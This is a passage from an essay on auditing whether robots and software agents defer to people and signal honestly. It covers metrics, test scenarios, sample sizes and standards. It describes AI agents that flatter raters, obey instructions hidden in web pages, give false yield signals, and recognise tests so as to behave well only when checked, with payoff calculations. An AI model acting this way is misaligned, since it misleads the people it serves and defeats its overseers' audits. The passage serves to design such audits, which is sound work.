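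A machine trained to defer may also learn to flatter, because the person it defers to is often the one who rates it. Suppose the designer with the pale grey text rates her agent's responses from 1 to 5. She gives a 4 when it keeps her text and calls it elegant, and a 3 when it keeps her text and warns that many people will struggle to read it. Both responses defer to her, but training on her ratings makes praise more common and warnings rarer.

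The trouble comes from using one rating for both whether the agent left the designer's text alone and whether a warning was justified. A developer can score these separately, checking the file's history for the first and measuring the text's contrast for the second. Matched pairs could help, as they did in SALSA. The designer's text would be readable in one version of the page and unreadable in the other. The agent should leave both as they are and warn her only about the second, because praising both would be flattery and changing the second would not be deference.

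This works only where there is a fact to check. Developers can't measure whether a layout is elegant, so they will still rely on ratings for such judgments and will probably miss some flattery.

Servility is a different problem, in which a machine learns to yield without learning who is entitled to priority, and so gives way to everyone on everything. A servile hospital robot would hold up an urgent blood delivery for staff on their way to lunch, even if the hospital had given the delivery priority. A servile software agent might obey a stranger's instructions hidden in a web page.

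OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a "Chain of Command" that determines which ones apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. It also names categories of instruction that a model should not simply obey. Robots need something similar in their training, including encounters in which the robot should go first.

In SALSA, training that taught only caution made OmniVLA more careful but even worse at distinguishing people from objects. With the danger stage alone, its near-collisions fell by 57.6%, but the share of pairs in which it left more room for the person also fell, from 52.8% to 36%. Deference training that leaves out priority could blur distinctions in the same way.

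### Pleasing the grader

A harder objection is that training may teach a model to please its grader, so that it defers to people only when the grader wants it to. This problem is easy to miss when the grader and the user want the same thing, because the model then behaves just like one that defers to the user.

A model that defers to people behaves differently from one that has learned to please its grader only when a person's request conflicts with how the grader scores the work. For example, a designer might ask an agent to leave a half-written caption alone, while the grader scores only how finished the page looks. The model that defers to her leaves the caption as it is, and the one that has learned to please the grader completes it.

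One reply is to have the grader reward what the user wants and penalise false signals heavily. This helps only if the grader catches them. Suppose the grader in the reward example catches a false yield signal with probability q. Signalling and then going earns an average reward of 1 − 5 × q, compared with 0.8 for signalling and waiting. Waiting earns more only if q is above 0.04, so a grader that catches fewer than one false signal in 25 still trains the robot to mislead people. Raising the penalty to 50 would lower the threshold to one in 250.

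That calculation assumes that the machine can't tell when someone is checking. If it can, and the developer checks one encounter in ten, the machine can wait in that one and drive on in the other nine. It then averages 0.98 points, more than the 0.8 it would earn by always waiting, and passes every check. A larger penalty makes no difference, because the machine never incurs it.

Developers can make checks harder for an agent to recognise by scoring records of ordinary sessions instead of staging special tests. They can also ask the people who were there. A designer can say whether the agent changed her caption after promising to leave it alone, and the agent's flattery is less likely to affect that answer than her answer about how much she liked working with it.

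## Auditing whether signals match behaviour

A developer that checks its own machines has an interest in the result, so a hospital that buys delivery robots or a city that issues permits may want an outside auditor. The auditor has to check that the machine gives way when it should, signals early enough to be useful, is understood by the people around it, and then does what it signalled.

One score can't cover all of this. Suppose nurses who have priority meet a robot at a doorway 200 times:

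| | Robot waited | Robot went first |
|---|---|---|
| It signalled that it would wait | 156 | 4 |
| It gave no signal | 25 | 15 |

The robot gave way in 181 encounters, or about 91%. In 25 of those, the nurse had to guess that it was waiting. It went anyway in four of the 160 cases where it signalled that it would wait, a false-yield rate of 2.5%.

The false-yield rate is the share of the robot's yield signals that were false. A company judged on this rate alone could lower it by making the robot signal less often, or only when a nurse is already in the doorway. The auditor therefore also has to report how often the robot gave way, how often it signalled and how early.

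### Scenarios

Pirk, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies*, describe five short encounters that other laboratories can repeat:

- **Frontal approach.** A person and a robot walk and drive towards each other with room to pass, and the robot should move over early.
- **Intersection wait.** Their paths cross at right angles. The person keeps walking, and the robot should slow down, stop and continue once the person is out of sight.
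- **Intersection gesture.** Both stop, the person waves the robot through, and it should go.
- **Narrow doorway.** Whoever reaches the door first goes first, so the robot has to wait outside if the person gets there before it.
- **Blind corner.** They surprise each other at a corner. The robot should yield, or avoid the situation by anticipating it.

After each run, the person rates four or five statements, such as "The robot obstructed my path", from 1 to 5. The team used these ratings to compare two controllers in the frontal approach, with 20 runs each. The average score rose from 2.2 with a standard controller to 4.3 with one that had also learned from recordings of expert driving. Agreement that it was clear what the robot wanted to do rose from 2.6 to 4.3. But all 300 recordings showed the frontal approach, the same situation as the test, so the result is little evidence of how the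 robot would behave at a doorway.

The team told people in the frontal approach that the robot was expected to yield, so they didn't need a signal to know it. An auditor of signals would have to leave out that hint. The auditor would also have to add encounters in which the robot has priority and signals that it will go, because the robot yields in most of the protocol's scenarios and someone who always assumes that it will wait would usually be right.

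*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) lists a suitable pair of scenarios. When a robot wants to enter a room that someone is leaving, it should let the person out first. When the robot is leaving and the person wants to enter, the robot should go first. A robot could pass under this rule and fail under one based on order of arrival, or the reverse, so the auditor has to write down who has priority before the first run.

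In guidelines published in a journal in 2025, Francis and colleagues also propose a "scenario card" for each type of encounter. The card lists the layout, what the robot and the person are trying to do, the ideal outcome, the ways the robot can fail, and how to recognise the same encounter in a recording. An auditor can use a card for frontal approaches to stage one in a laboratory and to count them in street video. Francis and colleagues advise against defining a scenario so narrowly that it excludes things people do, such as stopping to answer a phone.

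They also advise developers to test a controller in simulation before trying it with people, and to use validated surveys once it is reliable. Developers should state every threshold they chose and report distributions as well as averages, because an average clearance of 90 centimetres can include a run in which the robot hit somebody.

The 19 measures that Francis and colleagues recommend, such as collisions, path length and distance to people, are less useful here because none compares a signal with what the robot did next. They acknowledge that standard measures ignore lights and sounds. Some of the 19, such as time spent stationary, also penalise a robot for waiting. An auditor who uses these should exclude time spent waiting for someone who has priority.

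The method that Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon propose for vehicle displays has a similar gap. Its questions fall into seven categories, from cost to readability, but none covers whether the vehicle does what it signals. The score for understanding also depends on how many people know what a display means after nine encounters, but a hospital visitor may have only one.

### Measuring a single encounter

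To judge whether a robot moved over in time, an auditor can calculate from each moment's positions and speeds how close the two parties would come if neither changed course. Goyal and colleagues used this minimum predicted distance, MPD, in their hallway studies. Let Δp be the robot's position relative to the person and Δv its velocity relative to the person. The time left until they are closest is

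τ = max(0, −(Δp · Δv) / |Δv|²)

and the distance between their centres at that time is

MPD = |Δp + τ × Δv|

The dot means that one multiplies the forward parts together, multiplies the sideways parts together and adds the results.

Suppose the robot is 6 metres ahead of a nurse and 0.2 metres to one side, and they are closing at 1.5 metres per second. Then Δp is (6, 0.2) and Δv is (−1.5, 0), so τ is 9 / 2.25, or 4 seconds. By then the 6-metre gap will have closed, leaving a predicted clearance of 0.2 metres between their centres, so they would collide.

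Now the robot starts to drift away from the nurse's line at 0.2 metres per second, so Δv is (−1.5, 0.2). The time to the closest point becomes 8.96 / 2.29, or 3.91 seconds. They will then be 0.13 metres apart lengthways and 0.98 metres apart sideways, which gives a clearance of about 0.99 metres, above the 0.8-metre comfort threshold that Goyal and colleagues used. Even this slow drift resolves the conflict, provided that the robot keeps it up.

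The conflict-resolution time shows whether it does:

conflict-resolution time = t_c − t*

Here t_c is the moment when the two are closest, and t* is the earliest moment from which the MPD stays at or above the threshold until t_c. In the example the result is about 3.9 seconds. If the robot straightens out after one second, when it is only 0.4 metres to the side, the predicted clearance drops from 0.99 to 0.4 metres, so the first second doesn't count. During that second, the robot's movement alone falsely signalled to the nurse that it would yield.

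A robot that starts to drift later has to drift faster. If it starts when it is 3 metres away, drifting at 0.2 metres per second gives a clearance of only 0.6 metres, and it needs about 0.31 metres per second to reach the threshold.

The choice of threshold also matters. If it were 1 metre instead of 0.8, the early drift would never count as having settled the conflict. Tran and colleagues gave up on pooling the results of experiments on vehicle displays partly because researchers often used the same name for different measures. An auditor should publish the formula and the threshold with the score.

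### Who did the avoiding

A comfortable clearance can be entirely the person's doing. To find out, Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, calculate each party's share of the avoidance. They start with a measure of conflict,

C = max(0, 1 − MPD / d₀)

where d₀ is the sum of the two parties' radii. C is 1 when they are heading for a direct hit and 0 when they would just miss. At each step, the method compares C with what it would have been if the robot had kept its previous velocity. The difference is the robot's contribution, and the same comparison gives the person's.

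In another version of the nurse example, with d₀ at 1 metre, the robot drifts at 0.15 metres per second and the nurse drifts the other way at 0.05. Together they reduce C from 0.80 to 0.01. Without the robot's drift, C would have been 0.60, so the robot contributed 0.59. Without the nurse's drift, C would have been 0.20, so she contributed about 0.20, which means the robot did 75% of the avoiding.

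Probst and colleagues also give conflict less weight the longer the parties have until their closest point. The weight rises evenly from 0 at twelve seconds before that point to 1 when they reach it. Without this weighting, two people 100 metres apart on the same line would already be in full conflict. Any conflict that neither party removes is assigned to a third share, called "time". In their simulations of a head-on meeting, a party that stepped aside alone had a 100% share, and two parties following the same rules had 50% each. When neither reacted, they collided and the "time" share was 100%.

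A share doesn't measure whether anyone behaved well. The team gives the example of a robot that comes up behind a slow walker. If the robot goes round her, her share of the avoidance is 0%, which is fine because she can't see the robot. If the robot keeps going and she has to jump out of the way, her share is 100%. If a robot met her face to face and its own share was 0%, that would be rude at best.

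A second measure, engagement, scores actions that make a conflict worse. It could pick out a robot that cuts back in front of a mobility scooter, as Mark Chaney described one doing in West Hollywood. But a pedestrian who slows down with a robot close behind her also scores higher, though she has done nothing wrong. An auditor therefore needs the priority rule and the video as well as the score.

All these formulas are based on straight-line movement across open floor. At a doorway, where walls restrict movement, it is more informative to record who went through first, how long the person waited and whether the robot had signalled.

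### How many encounters are enough

A robot that gives no false yield signals in 300 encounters could still give them occasionally. If it gives them in a fraction p of encounters, the chance of seeing none in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the largest p for which that chance is at least 5%. This is about 3 / n, or 1% for 300 encounters.

| Encounters without a false signal | 95% upper bound on the false-yield rate |
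|---|---|
| 18 | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

People in Kaleefathullah and colleagues' simulator had seen 18 correct signals before the light failed. Pirk and colleagues found batches of 30 sufficient for stable average ratings, but a batch that size would miss a false-yield rate of nearly one in ten. The last row is roughly what a pedestrian in Millard-Ball's crossing game would need, with the losses used earlier, before it made sense to trust a car's signal completely.

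Three hundred encounters is a realistic number. Each run in Pirk and colleagues' protocol takes 15 to 45 seconds and the questions take another 20 to 40, so 300 runs would take about three to seven hours, plus the time to reset between runs. At the same pace, 3,000 runs would take at least 29 hours.

The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent. If low sun blinds the robot's camera, 300 runs on a cloudy day won't reveal the problem. The auditor should spread the encounters over different people, places, times and lighting, and include enough encounters with each group of people. If 30 of the 300 involve wheelchair users and all go well, the bound for wheelchair users is 9.5%, not 1%.

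A company could also repeat the test until it passes. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing a batch of 300 trials without a failure, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten batches. The report has to include every batch, and the count should restart after any change to the software that controls yielding or signalling.

The auditor must decide in advance what counts as a false signal. In a doorway test, a signal could count as false if the robot indicates that it will wait but enters before the person is through, unless the person waves it on first. Someone needs to be ready to stop the robot, and a dummy can replace the person in the runs most likely to fail.

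### When ratings and behaviour disagree

In one of Pirk and colleagues' blind-corner runs, the robot drove onto a person's foot. An onlooker would hardly have noticed, but the participant strongly disagreed that the robot had moved to avoid them. Asking people straight after an encounter can reveal problems that are not visible on video.

The opposite happened in Goyal and colleagues' hallway study, where the choice of controller changed how people walked but not how they rated the clarity of the robot's intention. A questionnaire can only measure what people noticed and remembered, and their answers depend on how they understood the question.

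People's experience with robots also affects their ratings. Researchers told Francis and colleagues that newcomers forgave a robot's errors less than roboticists did, and that the staff who looked after the robots every day forgave the most. A company that tests its robot on its own employees will probably get higher scores than newcomers would give.

An audit may also record behaviour that makes a robot look better at avoiding people than it is. Francis and colleagues report several cases of robots that had a good record of avoiding the development team and then collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without realising it, to keep out of the robots' way, so the low collision counts partly reflected their caution. Measuring each robot's share of the avoidance might have exposed this earlier, though not if the developers kept so far away that no conflict arose.

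When how people move and what they say disagree, averaging the two would hide the problem. If people walk smoothly but say they felt threatened, the robot may be passing too close or too fast. If they like the robot but hesitate in front of it, its signal isn't clear enough. If they like it and step out when it is about to move, they trust it too much.

### Auditing a software agent

On a shared canvas, an auditor can test deference by having a tester start editing a caption just as the agent is about to rewrite it, then checking whose version remains. The timing should vary, so that some edits come just before the agent's change, some during it and some just after. The auditor should also run the same task without the tester's edit, because leaving the caption alone is evidence of deference only if the agent would otherwise have changed it.

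Some edits should be easy to misread, such as a change to one caption out of twelve. Others should come after the agent has promised to leave something alone. An agent that writes "I'll leave the header to you" and then changes the header has given a false yield signal, and the same sample-size table applies. Scripts can stage thousands of such collisions with little effort, but repeating one collision 3,000 times doesn't produce 3,000 independent trials, just as 3,000 passes down one corridor don't.

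A second count covers human work that the agent reverted. Suppose a designer makes 40 edits in an afternoon, and three are gone by the end. She removed one herself, so the agent overwrote two of 40, or 5%. Simply comparing files will miss some cases, because the agent can keep her text but hide it behind a picture. It can also restore its own version the next morning, so the auditor has to check again later.

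Time to stop is the time between the person pressing "stop" and the agent's last change. If an agent makes two changes a second and takes three seconds to stop, the person has six more changes to undo. The worst case matters more than the average, because one late command might send an e-mail. The auditor should also check that the agent made its last change before announcing that it had stopped. If the announcement came first, it was false, even if the delay was short.

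Auditing depends on a record that the agent cannot edit. The software that hosts the document should log every change with its time, its author, and the content before and after, along with every message the person saw. An outsider should be able to start from the original file, apply the logged changes in order and arrive at the final one. If the result is different, something is missing from the log. Running the agent again cannot replace this check, because language models often give different answers to the same request.

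Session logs contain people's drafts and mistakes, so designers may reasonably object to handing them over. Staged sessions avoid this problem. For real sessions, the auditor could check the changes to a document with each one labelled only "person" or "agent".

### What the standards require

ISO 4448, the International Organization for Standardization's series of standards for pavement robots, is mostly unfinished. Part 1, published as a technical report (ISO, 2024), is an overview and sets no requirements. It outlines further parts on how robots should behave on footways, how they should signal to people, and a "journey data recorder", which could give auditors the kind of log described above.

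Part 8, on signals, would be the natural place for a test. ISO received the proposal for Part 8 in May 2024 and listed it at the earliest stage of development. Part 5, on where robots may go, and Part 7, on behaviour, have the same status.

Part 3, which deals with how far ahead a robot plans, has got further. ISO registered it as a project in May 2026, and an ISO working group had prepared a draft by June. In its proposal, ISO criticises robots that look only two or three seconds ahead and then correct their course suddenly. It calls for measurable planning and "legible movement patterns that telegraph intent". If the final text keeps this, it could lead to a test of whether people can read a robot's movement, but testing whether the robot does what it signalled would be a further step.

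ISO 13482 sets safety requirements for service robots. The 2014 edition is due for replacement. ISO registered the final draft of the new edition in July 2025 but had not yet approved it as of June 2026. The draft's stated scope covers hazards, including physical contact between robots and people, but does not mention signals about who goes first.

IEEE 7001, a 2022 engineering standard, sets out levels of transparency for all autonomous systems, with separate levels for groups such as users, bystanders and accident investigators. A buyer could use it to specify what a robot must record or explain. It is too general to specify how a robot should behave when it meets someone at a doorway, and a robot that keeps excellent records of why it drove on may still have misled a nurse about what it would do.

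ISO's *Road vehicles*, a 2025 document on visual signals from automated vehicles, gives design guidance, not requirements. Its clause on evaluation takes up less than a page, but its annex of traffic situations that call for communication runs to more than 20 pages and could be a good source of test scenarios.

As of mid-2026, no published part of ISO 4448 requires evidence that a robot's signals match its behaviour, and the stated aims of the other standards don't include this. A city or hospital that wants such evidence has to require it in the permit or contract.

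### Tests that the machine or its operator can recognise

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only then. Researchers had found higher emissions when they measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. A robot or software agent could similarly pass an audit by deferring to people only when it detects a test, and a system that has learned to score well in evaluations might do this without anyone having intended it.

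People can also make an agent behave better in an audit than in daily use without any trick in the software. An operator who knows the date of an audit can put its best remote supervisors on duty, clean the sensors and lower the speed limit. A developer who knows the five scenarios can train the agent for them. The improved controller in Pirk and colleagues' experiment was trained for one.

Unannounced observation makes this harder. The auditor films encounters on an ordinary pavement and counts how often each robot signalled, waited or went ahead. The film also shows the people such robots normally meet, whom ISO describes as "inattentive, uninvolved, unprotected and untrained". Few volunteers in an experiment fit that description.

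Suppose a robot gives no false signals in 300 staged encounters and six in 300 on the street. If the true rate were the same in both places, the chance that all six would happen on the street is one in 64. The difference is probably real, but it doesn't prove that the robot detected the test, because a street is also busier and less predictable. To find out whether it did, the auditor has to keep the encounter the same and change only the clues that it is a test. For example, a robot can meet the same person at the same doorway with and without researchers in view, and a software agent can get the same task in a folder called "evaluation" and in one that looks like somebody's work.

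Francis and colleagues point out that field observers can't repeat a particular encounter, and that filming passers-by raises questions of privacy and consent. Relevant encounters may also be rare. If a robot has to give way ten times an hour, an observer needs about 30 hours to see 300 cases. The observer may be unable to tell whether a robot that stopped was yielding or stuck.

An auditor can use the robot's log to find out why it signalled that it would wait and then drove on. The auditor notes the time and what the light showed, then asks the operator for the log of that minute. If the robot was planning to drive on while its light signalled that it would wait, the fault lies between the planner and the light. If the plan changed after the signal, the designers need to make the decision to wait harder to reverse. The operator doesn't know which minutes the auditor watched until the request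 arrives, so it has to keep all its logs long enough to answer.
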